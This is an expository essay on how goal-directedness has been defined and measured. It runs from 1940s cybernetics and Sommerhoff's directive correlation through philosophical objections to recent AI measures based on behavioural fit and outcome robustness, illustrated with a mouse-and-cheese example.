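# The intentional stance, cybernetics and the measurement of goal-directedness

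## Two ways to measure whether a system pursues a goal

People call a system goal-directed when they say that it does things for the sake of some end. A salmon swimming to the stream where it hatched is a standard example, a thermostat is a borderline case, and a falling stone is a standard counterexample. Philosophers and biologists argued over goal-directedness for much of the twentieth century. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to quantify it, partly because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals. Their measures fall into two families, each based on an older account of purpose.

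A small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference. A mouse stands between two cells. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right cell, and the mouse can see which. It goes left or right and either gets the cheese or does not. We can add two observers who watch the mouse once a day for a few weeks.

The first observer tests the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese. Each day she writes down where a mouse that wanted the cheese would go, then checks whether it went there. The second observer looks only at outcomes. He checks whether the mouse ends up with the cheese, how unlikely that would be by chance, and whether it would still happen if someone moved the cheese at the last moment or set the mouse down somewhere else.

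The first observer uses a *behavioural-fit measure*, which scores a system by how well the hypothesis that it pursues a goal predicts its behaviour. The second uses an *outcome-robustness measure*, which scores a system by how improbable the outcome it reaches is, or by how reliably it reaches that outcome from varied starts and despite disturbances. If the mouse walks to the cheese every day and follows the cheese when someone moves it, the two observers agree.

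### Where the two observers disagree

Suppose instead that the mouse always runs away from the cheese. The first observer gets her first few predictions wrong, then sees the pattern and can predict every move from the position of the cheese. The second observer records a mouse that never gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure resembles the first observer's in this case, since a system that does as badly as possible by some standard can score as high as one that does as well as possible. They find this defensible because such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than success would be. They also mention an easy fix, which is to put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than random, but they leave it out for simplicity.

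The second observer assumed that the goal was cheese. If he decides instead that the goal is to be where the cheese is not, the mouse succeeds every day and the two observers no longer disagree. The verdict therefore depends a good deal on who picks the goal, and when. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes an outcome measure that takes the system's preferences as given. If they are unknown, the observer has to use some of the evidence to infer them, and only the remaining evidence can count towards the claim that the system is good at satisfying them.

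The opposite disagreement is harder to repair. Put the mouse in a maze and let it turn at random at every junction. One door in the maze opens only inwards, and the cheese is behind it. "It wants the cheese" is now useless for predicting the next turn, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system choosing uniformly at random gets the lowest score their measure allows, which is zero. Yet given enough time this mouse always ends up with the cheese, wherever one sets it down. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The maze with the mouse in it seems to qualify. (Flint would credit the whole arrangement, not the mouse. He argues that one often cannot say which part of a system is doing the optimizing.)

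Disturbances can also separate two systems that look identical until something changes. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program now loses to almost anybody. Shah concludes that when we say a system has a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in circumstances we have not yet seen.

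This makes the two observers' methods more similar than they first looked. If the first observer tests her predictions under changed conditions, she is testing robustness too, but she has to make the changes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies to the situations a system actually meets, and that a shift in those situations can change the score.

### Policies, utility functions and logarithms

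Both families of measures need a description of the system and of the goal. The behavioural-fit measures also need a way to score predictions.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. When the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are swapped when the cheese is on the right. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) includes everything the system has observed and done so far in the "situation", so that a policy can describe a system that learns. A policy describes behaviour completely without referring to its purpose.

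A *utility function* represents the goal by assigning numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the system is supposed to aim at. MacDermott and colleagues assign +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Other measures need less information. Yudkowsky can work with only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, and Flint with a set of target states that a system either reaches or does not. A ranking or a target set is easier to specify, but neither can express that one outcome is slightly better than a second and vastly better than a third.

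A utility function predicts behavior only when combined with an assumption about competence. Predicting that a mouse will probably go left requires knowing both that it values cheese at +1 and how competently it pursues what it values. If the mouse is assumed never to err, a single wrong turn refutes the hypothesis that it values cheese. Both Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for imperfect agents, in different ways.

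The usual score for a prediction is its *log-probability*. Before each move, a forecaster states a probability for every option. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the move that occurred. The best possible score is zero, which she gets if she was certain and right. All other scores are negative, and if she was certain of the wrong move, her score is negative infinity. Logarithms are convenient because scores for successive moves can be added, whereas the probabilities would have to be multiplied.

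If a mouse goes to the cheese eight times in ten, a forecaster who gives that move a probability of 0.8 each day has an average log score of −0.50, using natural logarithms. A forecaster who has no idea and says 0.5 averages −0.69. One who says 0.99 averages about −0.93, worse than the forecaster with no idea, because she scores −4.6 on each of the two misses. The log score therefore rewards confidence that matches how often the mouse makes the move. The forecaster who says 0.5 is a natural baseline, and a goal hypothesis has predictive value only if it scores better than that.

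The size of these numbers depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives *bits* and the natural logarithm gives *nats*, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. If the mouse gets the cheese twenty days running, the chance that coin-flipping would have done as well is about one in a million, which is 20 bits or 13.9 nats. Yudkowsky uses bits and MacDermott and colleagues use nats, so the same quantity is a number about 30 per cent smaller in their paper than in his text.

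Using the same unit for both measures can also mislead. On a single day, a mouse that always finds the cheese scores exactly 1 bit with either observer. The first observer's bit is how much her forecast improves on a coin flip. The second observer gets 1 bit by counting outcomes, because half of the possible ones are at least as good as what the mouse got. The figures match because the example is so small. For the fleeing mouse, the first figure stays at 1 bit, and the second drops to zero if cheese is still the goal.

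### A goal lies in the future

Explaining behaviour by its goal raises an old difficulty. We say the mouse runs left because of the cheese it is going to eat, but it eats the cheese after the run, and causes come before their effects. If a cat interrupts, the mouse never eats the cheese, even though it ran. So the goal cannot cause the behaviour that leads to it.

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes two traditional ways to explain goal-directed behaviour without saying that a future goal causes it. Both identify an earlier cause. The first is an intention. A mouse runs to the cheese because it already has a representation of the cheese in its head. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that this cannot explain how a tadpole turns into a frog, a process he thought plainly goal-directed although no part of the tadpole wants anything. The second, proposed by the biologist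 Ernst Mayr, is an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, that is in place before the process begins. Nagel objected to this too, because observers judge that a process has a goal without ever seeing the program. Okasha finds this objection weak because how we usually recognise a thing is separate from what makes it that thing.

In the accounts behind both families of measures, a future goal does not have to cause present behaviour. The cyberneticians, who studied control in machines and animals together, pointed to negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal state corrects the behaviour, so all the causes are in the present. For Daniel Dennett, the philosopher behind the behavioural-fit measures, we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. On that view the goal is part of the observer's prediction and does not have to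 act from the future. MacDermott and colleagues keep one causal condition, which runs forwards in time, by giving a system a score of zero for any goal that its decisions cannot affect.

### Eighty years, with a gap

| Year | Work | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" | Purpose as behaviour under negative feedback |
| 1950 | Sommerhoff, *Analytical Biology* | Purpose as a mathematical relation between a response and its circumstances |
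| 1971 | Dennett, "Intentional Systems" | Goals and beliefs as tools of prediction |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Improbability of the outcome, in bits |
| 2018 | Orseau and colleagues | Probability that a system is an agent and not a mere device |
| 2020 | Flint | Reaching a target from many starts, despite disturbance |
| 2024 | MacDermott and colleagues | Predictive value of a goal, compared with chance |

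The long gap before 2008 is partly an effect of which works the table includes, since philosophers went on writing about goals into the 1970s. But Okasha confirms that interest then fell away. He connects this with the decline of cybernetics, with a widespread sense that the leading analyses had failed, and with a turn among philosophers of biology towards *function*, a word that biologists use far more often than "goal". The two can differ. In an example by the philosopher Larry Wright, plankton move up and down in the water each day. Their goal, which one can establish with artificial lamps, is to keep the light constant. The function of the movement, according to Wright, is to keep their oxygen supply constant. (Okasha thinks that escape from predators is the likelier benefit, which leaves the distinction intact.)

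### What counts as inheritance

Given that gap, a new measure can resemble an old account without being derived from it, so it helps to distinguish three grades of connection.

The strongest is *acknowledged descent*, where authors cite a source and build on it. Orseau and colleagues present their two kinds of description, agent and device, as formal counterparts of two of Dennett's explanatory strategies. MacDermott and colleagues say their method is "based on Dennett's idea". Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe the definition by Orseau and colleagues as explicitly based on Dennett's intentional stance, and *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) names the stance in its title. However, Orseau and colleagues set aside another of Dennett's strategies, the design stance, in a footnote, and MacDermott and colleagues adapt their mathematics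 from inverse reinforcement learning, a field that infers goals from observed behaviour.

Two accounts have *shared structure* when they impose the same conditions and those conditions play the same role, whether or not the later author knew the earlier account. Nagel, defending the cybernetic view, required that a goal-directed system be able to reach its goal from multiple starting points and stay on course despite external disturbance. Flint's definition includes closely similar requirements, though he relates his work to Yudkowsky, other recent writing on AI, and the theory of dynamical systems, and names no cybernetician. The match is incomplete because Nagel also required the system to stay on course through internal adjustments that compensate for the disturbance, and Flint does not.

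The weakest grade is mere likeness. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying an object through its input, its output and the relation between them. Orseau and colleagues also describe a system by its inputs and outputs. But so does an amplifier's specification, so the resemblance is too general to be evidence of much.

Yudkowsky's essay does not fit neatly into any of the three. He writes that a goal hypothesis must shorten the total description of what we observe, and that we can use this criterion to decide when to take "the intentional stance". The phrase is Dennett's, and although the essay does not name him, Yudkowsky seems to have encountered the idea, directly or at second hand. He uses it to decide whether to treat something as an optimizer. He measures *how much* it optimizes by counting outcomes, and this measure shows no debt to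 Dennett.

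## Purpose as behaviour corrected by feedback

The cybernetic account of purpose grew out of anti-aircraft gunnery. Early in the Second World War, gunners coped reasonably well with heavy bombers, which flew slowly and fairly straight, but badly with the small, agile fighters that escorted them. According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), a shell needed up to 20 seconds to climb to the height where it was meant to explode, and by then the target could be two miles further on. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a machine that would use an aircraft's past positions to predict statistically where it would be when the shell arrived.

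Wiener tried to build this predictor with the engineer Julian Bigelow. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. Engineers already knew negative feedback from thermostats and steam-engine governors. In their 1943 paper, Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth applied it to machines, animals and people.

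### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object from the outside, deliberately leaving out what it consists of and how its parts work together. The object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, its input is any outside event that changes it, and its behaviour is any change in it relative to its surroundings. They admit that almost everything behaves by this definition, so they narrow the term with a series of divisions. Each row of the table below divides only the class that comes first in the row above.

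| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo. Random: a roulette wheel |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on | Feedback: a machine that steers by the light of its target. Non-feedback: a striking snake |
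| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object acts on where its target is going to be | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse. Non-predictive: an amoeba |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a mouse seeking cheese, that would be standing where the cheese is. The paper uses this definition to reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed so that its behaviour has no purpose. A clock serves its designer's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but its owner can just as well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

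Engineers use "feedback" broadly for any arrangement that returns some of the output as input. In an amplifier, the returned part adds to the incoming signal, which makes the feedback positive. Rosenblueth and colleagues mean the narrower, negative kind, in which the object's margin of error controls what it does next. Their example of behaviour without it is a snake striking at a frog. The strike is so fast that a nerve impulse would hardly have time to travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles before it ends. If the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the snake misses, whereas a pursuer with continuous feedback can turn and follow. The second observer tested the mouse for the same difference when he had someone move the cheese at the last moment.

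Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that steers by the light of a moving target may badly overshoot when the target turns. The overshoot produces an even stronger stimulus in the other direction, so the machine swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but if he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further and further as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. From this resemblance alone, they conjecture that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

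The patient is a problem for the definition in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. According to the paper, badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. When that happens, the patient's behaviour no longer meets the definition, even though he is clearly still trying to drink.

The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. A cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either, because smell gives it information about distance but not about time. The cat's prediction is first-order, since it extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's, and using a sling or a bow requires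 still higher orders. Rosenblueth and colleagues guess that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals, but they report no experiments on this.

These examples fit the scheme badly because it includes prediction only as a subdivision of feedback behaviour, and nobody can correct a stone's path after throwing it. Similarly, the anti-aircraft gun needed a predictor because no signal from the aircraft could change the shell's course once it had left the barrel. The scheme has no category for prediction that makes up for missing feedback.

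### Interpreted purpose and intrinsic purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They concede that this is vague and later call the definition "operationally largely meaningless", while insisting that the concept of purpose is useful. The definition is so vague that it could cover a burning candle. The candle supplies its own energy, so its behaviour is active, and anyone could interpret its burning as directed to the final condition in which the flame meets the candlestick.

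Elsewhere the paper calls the purpose of a voluntary act "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". On its account, when we decide to drink, we select the purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. The paper offers this as the reason that physiologists who stimulate the motor areas of the brain do not reproduce a voluntary movement: the experimenter triggers the output without triggering a purpose. These are claims about what happens inside the organism, which its method was supposed to leave out. The paper also calls the torpedo and similar machines "intrinsically purposeful", without mentioning an interpreter.

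Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of the word "intrinsic". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, explains the older one, which goes back to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose because its maker or user gave it one, while an organism's purpose is intrinsic because it comes from the organism's own activity. By that test the torpedo's purpose is extrinsic, like the knife's. Rosenblueth and colleagues instead call a purpose intrinsic when the object itself carries out the correction. The torpedo differs from the gun in correcting its own course, and that difference does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

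An observer can watch the torpedo steer, but he has to interpret what it is steering for. Near its end, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so the observer has to pick the final state before he can say what counts as an error. This is some way towards Dennett's view that observers attribute goals in order to predict behaviour, although Rosenblueth and colleagues clearly wanted purpose to depend less on the observer.

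Nahas traces the ambiguity to an American school of psychology that he calls purposive behaviourism, whose members treated purpose as a kind of observable behaviour. Several of them, including Edward Tolman and his teacher Ralph Barton Perry, had already compared organisms with machines such as thermostats. Wiener knew and learned from philosophers in this tradition, and Nahas complains that Wiener later named Leibniz as an ancestor of cybernetics but left these philosophers out.

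### A purposeful class without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet their classification includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their wording partly reconciles the two claims. An object can attain a goal only if signals from the goal direct it "at some time", whereas behaviour counts as non-feedback if no such signals modify it while it is under way. The snake, for example, sees the frog first and then strikes without further guidance.

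This accommodates the snake by stretching the term "feedback". A glimpse of the frog before the strike is ordinary input. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines feedback as control by the object's current error relative to its goal, and the snake's error has no influence once the strike is under way. If the snake turns its head until it faces the frog, that aiming could count as feedback, but the strike itself would still have none.

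Their other example is harder to defend. Someone may set a machine to run into a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light, so no signal from the object reaches it. If such a signal directed anything, it directed the person who set the machine. The machine is then like the gun, which they had refused to call purposeful because the purpose lay with its user. They cannot consistently call the machine purposeful and exclude the gun.

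The best repair is to drop the claim that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback and use feedback to define only the narrower, teleological class, as the paper's closing pages nearly do. But then the only criterion left for other purposeful behaviour is that it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, so a burning candle again counts as purposeful.

### Taylor's objections

Wiener had described the 1943 paper as a statement of programme for a large body of experimental work, and the philosopher Richard Taylor quoted that remark as a reason to examine the paper closely. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) observed that a perfectly static object would "behave" if the things around it moved, and that the paper does not define "correlation". Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that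 Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper, including their criteria for purpose, their idea of the vague as opposed to the general, and their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

The objection about the static object is easy to answer, because such an object supplies no energy and is therefore excluded at the first division. The objection about correlation is more serious, since every object ends up in some relation to something, as the candle does. "Final condition" is also a poor phrase, because a thermostat never reaches a condition in which its work is over. If a clock has no purpose because nothing finishes its movement, a thermostat should have none either. The cyberneticians could speak instead of a state to which the system returns, without weakening their account.

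In Taylor's best-known counterexample, as Malapi-Nelson reports it, a ship tows a torpedo by a rope attached to its nose. The torpedo eventually hits the ship, and if something knocks it sideways, the rope pulls it back into line. Taylor argued that it would therefore qualify as a teleological machine, which seems absurd.

Malapi-Nelson thinks the cyberneticians' strongest answer was that Taylor still thought of causes in a Newtonian way, while they were concerned with complex systems in which causes act non-linearly. That does not answer Taylor's rope example, which raises no question about non-linearity. The 1943 paper contains a better answer. The ship supplies the energy that moves the torpedo, so the torpedo's behaviour is passive and the question of purpose does not arise. Taylor could change the example by giving the torpedo a motor and leaving the rope only to turn its nose. The torpedo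 would then drive itself, and the pull of the rope would act as a signal for which way to turn. That would make it a crude target-seeking torpedo, and it is no longer obvious that calling it purposeful would be a mistake.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's own example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to our analysis whether a human being drives the car or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. This is fair as a point about method, because an observer who has only the movements of two cars must describe them alike if they move alike in all circumstances. But the example does not show how the observer identified the purpose, because the description of the case states it in advance. A car escorting the man might follow him along the same stretch of road, and an observer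 would have to see what happens when he stops to tell the two apart.

Rosenblueth and Wiener dismissed some of Taylor's complaints as merely verbal, above all the complaint that their "teleology" had little in common with the classical concept. People may define a technical term as they please, and the two had said openly that theirs did not involve a cause later than its effect. But the word was more than a label to them. Nahas records that in 1944 Wiener, John von Neumann and Howard Aiken planned to call their circle the Teleological Society. The 1943 paper also bases the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. An account that starts there has to fit what people ordinarily recognise as purpose, so Taylor was entitled to test it against ordinary cases.

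Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, identifies the critics' main target as the "black box" method, which leaves out an object's inner workings. If a mouse runs in a straight line at a steady speed, a cat can intercept it by extrapolating its path, or by turning so that the mouse stays at a constant bearing, which requires no extrapolation. The cat runs the same course either way, so the black box method can miss whether the cat is predicting the mouse's path.

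### Goals that do not exist, and too many that do

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further objections in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959). The first is that the goal-object may be missing. If a cat waits at an empty mousehole, there is no mouse to send it a signal or for it to reach a correlation with in time or space. Yet the cat is waiting for a mouse just as purposefully as if one were there.

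A defender of feedback can begin by distinguishing the target from the goal. The torpedo receives signals from the ship, but its goal is to hit the ship, and a collision that has not happened sends no signals. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room receives no signals from the warm room, which does not exist yet. "Signals from the goal" was therefore a poor description even of the cases that best suited the theory. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) gives a more careful description, in which a comparator computes the difference between a reference signal and a signal from the senses, and that difference drives the system. The goal is now a setting that exists in the present, and the object of the search need not exist.

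This reply works for the thermostat, but to apply it to the cat we would have to suppose that the cat has an inner setting that stands for something like "mouse in sight", and that it goes on waiting because its senses don't match that setting. But the mismatch stays the same whatever the cat does, so it keeps the cat at the hole without correcting anything. We would also need a reason to say that the setting stands for a mouse and not just for movement at the hole, and the 1943 method provides no way to determine what an inner state represents.

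Both older and newer accounts allow for the empty hole by appealing to something in the agent's mind. In 1917, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* provisionally defined an action as purposeful when it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. Because expectations can be false, this definition still applies when the mouse is missing. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* similarly argues that past experience, not a future event, guides people looking for misplaced car keys. In his second reply to the cyberneticians, in 1950, Taylor defined purpose in terms of belief and desire. The objection therefore succeeds against the theory as Rosenblueth and colleagues published it, and the available repairs add either an inner standard or a mental state.

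Scheffler's other objection is that the same behaviour fits many goals. The goal of a torpedo that homes on sound may be to reach the ship, to reach the noise of the propellers, to reach a position where its left and right sensors give equal readings, or to sink the ship. On an ordinary run, the torpedo's behaviour fits all of these goals equally well.

Feedback does better here than its critics might expect, because an experimenter can interfere with the system. If she drops a noisemaker into the water and the torpedo turns towards it, the ship as such was not the goal. If the torpedo would steer the same way towards a ship too strong for it to sink, sinking was not the goal either, even if the navy intended it to be. The same method works on a thermostat. If she holds a lamp next to its sensor, it will let the room go cold while keeping the sensor at the set temperature. The clause about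 interpretation permits any of these goals, but studying what the system corrects rules most of them out.

If no experiment separates two possible goals, the method cannot determine which one the system has. It also tends to place the goal nearer the sensor, in the signals the system receives, because correction is most reliable there. This is acceptable for a thermostat. But it implies that a cat that pounces on a clockwork mouse has got what it was after, a certain pattern of sights and sounds. We would normally say that the cat wanted a mouse and made a mistake. The feedback theory cannot describe that mistake, for the same reason that it cannot describe the cat's wait at the empty hole. The objections about absent goals and undecided goals also make each other worse. If an absent thing can be a goal, the cat at the hole might be waiting for a mouse, a vole or a shrew, and none of them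 is there to send a signal that would settle which.

One solution is to define the goal as whatever state the feedback loop settles into, without reference to an observer or an inner representation. Taylor gives a paraphrase that comes close to this in a footnote, in which negative feedback controls an object when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing. The paraphrase mentions no goal. Whether behaviour counts as purposive then depends entirely on what counts as a feedback loop, and Wimsatt remarks that both sides in the dispute had accepted that concept on more or less intuitive grounds. Many ordinary physical systems settle into a state and return to it after a push. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff proposed an alternative that tried to define purpose strictly enough to exclude them.

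## Purpose as directive correlation, and the problem of the ball in a bowl

Suppose a target can be at a bearing of 10, 20 or 30 degrees, and a gun can point in any of the same three directions. Only three of the nine possible combinations give a hit.

| | Gun at 10° | Gun at 20° | Gun at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at 10° | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Target at 20° | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| Target at 30° | Miss | Miss | Hit |

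A gunner who points the gun without looking hits one time in three on average, but one who first sights the target and sets the gun to its bearing hits every time, wherever the target stands. In *Analytical Biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) built his account of purpose on this kind of match, which he called *directive correlation*. He thought biologists were noticing it when they called an animal's behaviour purposive or its body adapted.

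The definition has four parts. The *coenetic variable* (from the Greek for "common") is an earlier state of affairs that influences both of the things that have to match. Here it is the target's bearing when the gunner sights it. The *circumstance* is the target's bearing when he fires, the *response* is the gun's bearing at that moment, and the *focal condition* is the later result, a hit. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, in respect of the focal condition, if, over some range of values of the coenetic variable, a different value would have changed both the circumstance and the response, and each resulting pair would still have led to the focal condition, whereas mismatched pairs would not.

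### What would have happened otherwise

If someone welds the gun at 20 degrees and the target happens to stand at 20 degrees, the gun hits. Someone who saw only that shot could not tell the welded gun from one the gunner had aimed. If the target had stood at 10 degrees, the gunner would have turned his gun, but the welded gun would have missed. A claim of directive correlation is therefore partly a claim about what would have happened if the target had been elsewhere. One can test that claim for a gun by moving the target and firing again, but for an extinct animal one has to infer it from what is known about how the animal worked.

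Sommerhoff regarded this as an objective fact about the physical system. The gun either would have turned or would not, whatever an onlooker thinks. His definition improves on the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which left the goal partly to an observer's interpretation, but it still allows too many goals. A hit also makes a noise at the target, so matching pairs produce the noise too, and we can suppose that mismatched pairs do not. We can use Sommerhoff's definition to determine whether a result is one of the gun's focal conditions, but not to pick out one of them as *the* goal.

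The gunner looks once, sets the gun and fires. He gets no information about his error, so there is no feedback loop. The same is true of a snake striking at a frog, a case the 1943 paper had trouble classifying. The frog's position when the snake sees it is the coenetic variable, and it determines both where the frog is a moment later and where the snake strikes. A gun that predicts an aircraft's position from its past path fits the definition equally well. Feedback is then one of several ways to produce a directive correlation. A homing torpedo produces a rapid series of them, with each correction matching the rudder to the ship's latest position.

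The response need not depend on a signal from the thing it has to match. A commuter and a train both arrive at a platform at 8.15 because both follow the same timetable. Had the timetable given 8.40, both would have arrived at 8.40, and the commuter would still have caught the train. The timetable is the coenetic variable. The commuter neither saw nor heard the train before leaving home, yet few people would deny that she went to the station to catch it.

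### Degree and time scale

Sommerhoff measured the *degree* of a directive correlation by the range of variation over which the match holds. If the gun's mounting jams at 25 degrees, the gun can match two of the three target positions. A better mounting covers all three, and a turret that turns full circle covers every position. A wide range also makes coincidence less plausible. If one of three gun settings were chosen at random for each of the three target positions, the chance of all three matching would be 1 in 27.

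The degree of directive correlation is useful for comparing two guns, or the same gun before and after a repair. It is much less useful for comparing a gun with a thermostat, because bearing and temperature have no common scale. The degree also does not depend on how likely the variations are. If targets only ever appear in the east, a turret that turns full circle has a higher degree of directive correlation than one that covers only the east, but it hits no more targets.

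Sommerhoff applied the definition on three time scales, which differ in the interval between the coenetic variable's action and the result. In behaviour the interval is short, as when a hawk sees a vole turn and turns after it. In individual development it can be years. A child who grows up among Finnish speakers learns Finnish, so at twenty the people around her understand her. Had her parents moved to Lisbon when she was born, her language and her neighbours' would both have been different, but they would still have matched. In evolution the interval covers many generations. A cold climate accounts for this winter's snow and also, through natural selection, for the hare's white winter coat, which matches the snow and so hides the hare from foxes.

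The hare shows how a match on one time scale can fail because there is no match on another. If the climate warms within a few decades, the hare will still turn white in winter even where the ground is brown, because it cannot change colour in response to bare soil. The evolutionary case also puts some strain on the definition. In a different climate the gunner would have been the same gunner, but natural selection would have favoured different hares and this one might never have existed, so the claim about what would otherwise have happened is about a lineage.

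### Adaptation as stability

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used a simpler idea than Sommerhoff's matched pairs. He argued from 1940 onwards that adaptation is a kind of stability. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, within the limits needed for survival. His account requires only that a system stay within certain bounds or return to them after a disturbance.

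Whether a system counts as well adapted depends on the variables chosen. A dead animal is in some respects more stable than a living one, and only tracking temperature and blood sugar keeps it from counting as well adapted. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is also stable, since it rolls back after a push.

Ashby had no strong reason to exclude the ball, because he mainly wanted to explain how a system could acquire a stability that it lacked. To demonstrate this, he built the homeostat, a machine made of four units, each with a pivoted magnet and each sending electric current to the others. When a magnet swung too far from its central position, a stepping switch in that unit changed to another of its 25 electrical settings. The switches kept stepping until they reached a combination, out of 390,625, in which all four magnets settled. If Ashby reversed one of the connections, the switches started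 stepping again and usually reached another stable combination. A ball has no such mechanism for regaining stability if someone turns the bowl over.

### Plasticity and the problem of failure

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite also considered the range of conditions under which a system succeeds. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), he defined the *variancy* of a system in a given initial state as the collection of sets of outside conditions under which it would reach the goal. A system shows *plasticity* if its variancy has more than one member, so that it can reach the same end under different conditions and by different chains of causes. The variancy of the welded gun has one member, since the gun hits only when the target is at 20 degrees, while that of the gunner's gun has three.

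Braithwaite wanted plasticity to explain how people predict from goals. Someone who has watched a cat find its way home from many places will expect it to do so from a new place, even without knowing which route it will take. But this approach relies on a record of success. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes what he calls the problem of failure, which is that some systems pursue goals they seldom or never reach, such as a machine whose badly damped feedback makes it overshoot its target every time. If the evidence for a goal is that the system has reached it, a system that always fails looks the same as one that has no goal.

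The obvious repair is to count what the system would have done in other conditions. No mouse comes out of the hole where the cat is waiting, but if one had, the cat would have chased it. Tugby argues that the simplest versions of this repair either run into counterexamples or become empty. Both kinds of case are easy to construct. The cat would have fled if the mouse had appeared together with a dog, so the cat fails the plain test even though it was hunting. If we add "provided that nothing interferes with the goal", we use the word we set out to define. And if we may vary the conditions however we like, a falling stone also passes the test, because it would have hit the mouse if the mouse had been underneath it.

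Sommerhoff's version excludes the stone because it requires the response to vary with the circumstances, and the stone would have fallen along the same line wherever the mouse was. The dog remains a problem because we have to specify which conditions stay fixed while the mouse's position varies, and this is hard to do without already knowing the cat's goal.

Tugby compares these difficulties with those of older attempts to define dispositions. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, but a glass wrapped in thick foam is still fragile even though it would survive the blow. After many attempts to fix the definition failed, some philosophers concluded that fragility is a real property that can't be defined by what would happen in various circumstances. Tugby thinks philosophers should at least explore the same conclusion about goal-directedness. Accepting it would mean abandoning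 the aim that Sommerhoff and Braithwaite shared, which was to account for purpose in terms that do not refer to purpose.

### Does independence exclude the ball?

The opposite difficulty is that the definitions are too broad. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so it is plastic. If someone nudges it on the way, it still gets there, so it is also *persistent*, meaning it returns to its course after a disturbance. A pendulum with a little friction behaves the same way. Yet few people would say that the ball rolls down in order to reach the bottom.

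Ernest Nagel accepted plasticity and persistence as marks of goal-directedness but denied that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), and again in lectures he published in 1977, he also required that the variables controlling the outcome be independent of one another, so that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of another at that moment. Okasha traces this requirement, which Nagel called "orthogonality" in the later work, to Sommerhoff, and finds it somewhat obscure.

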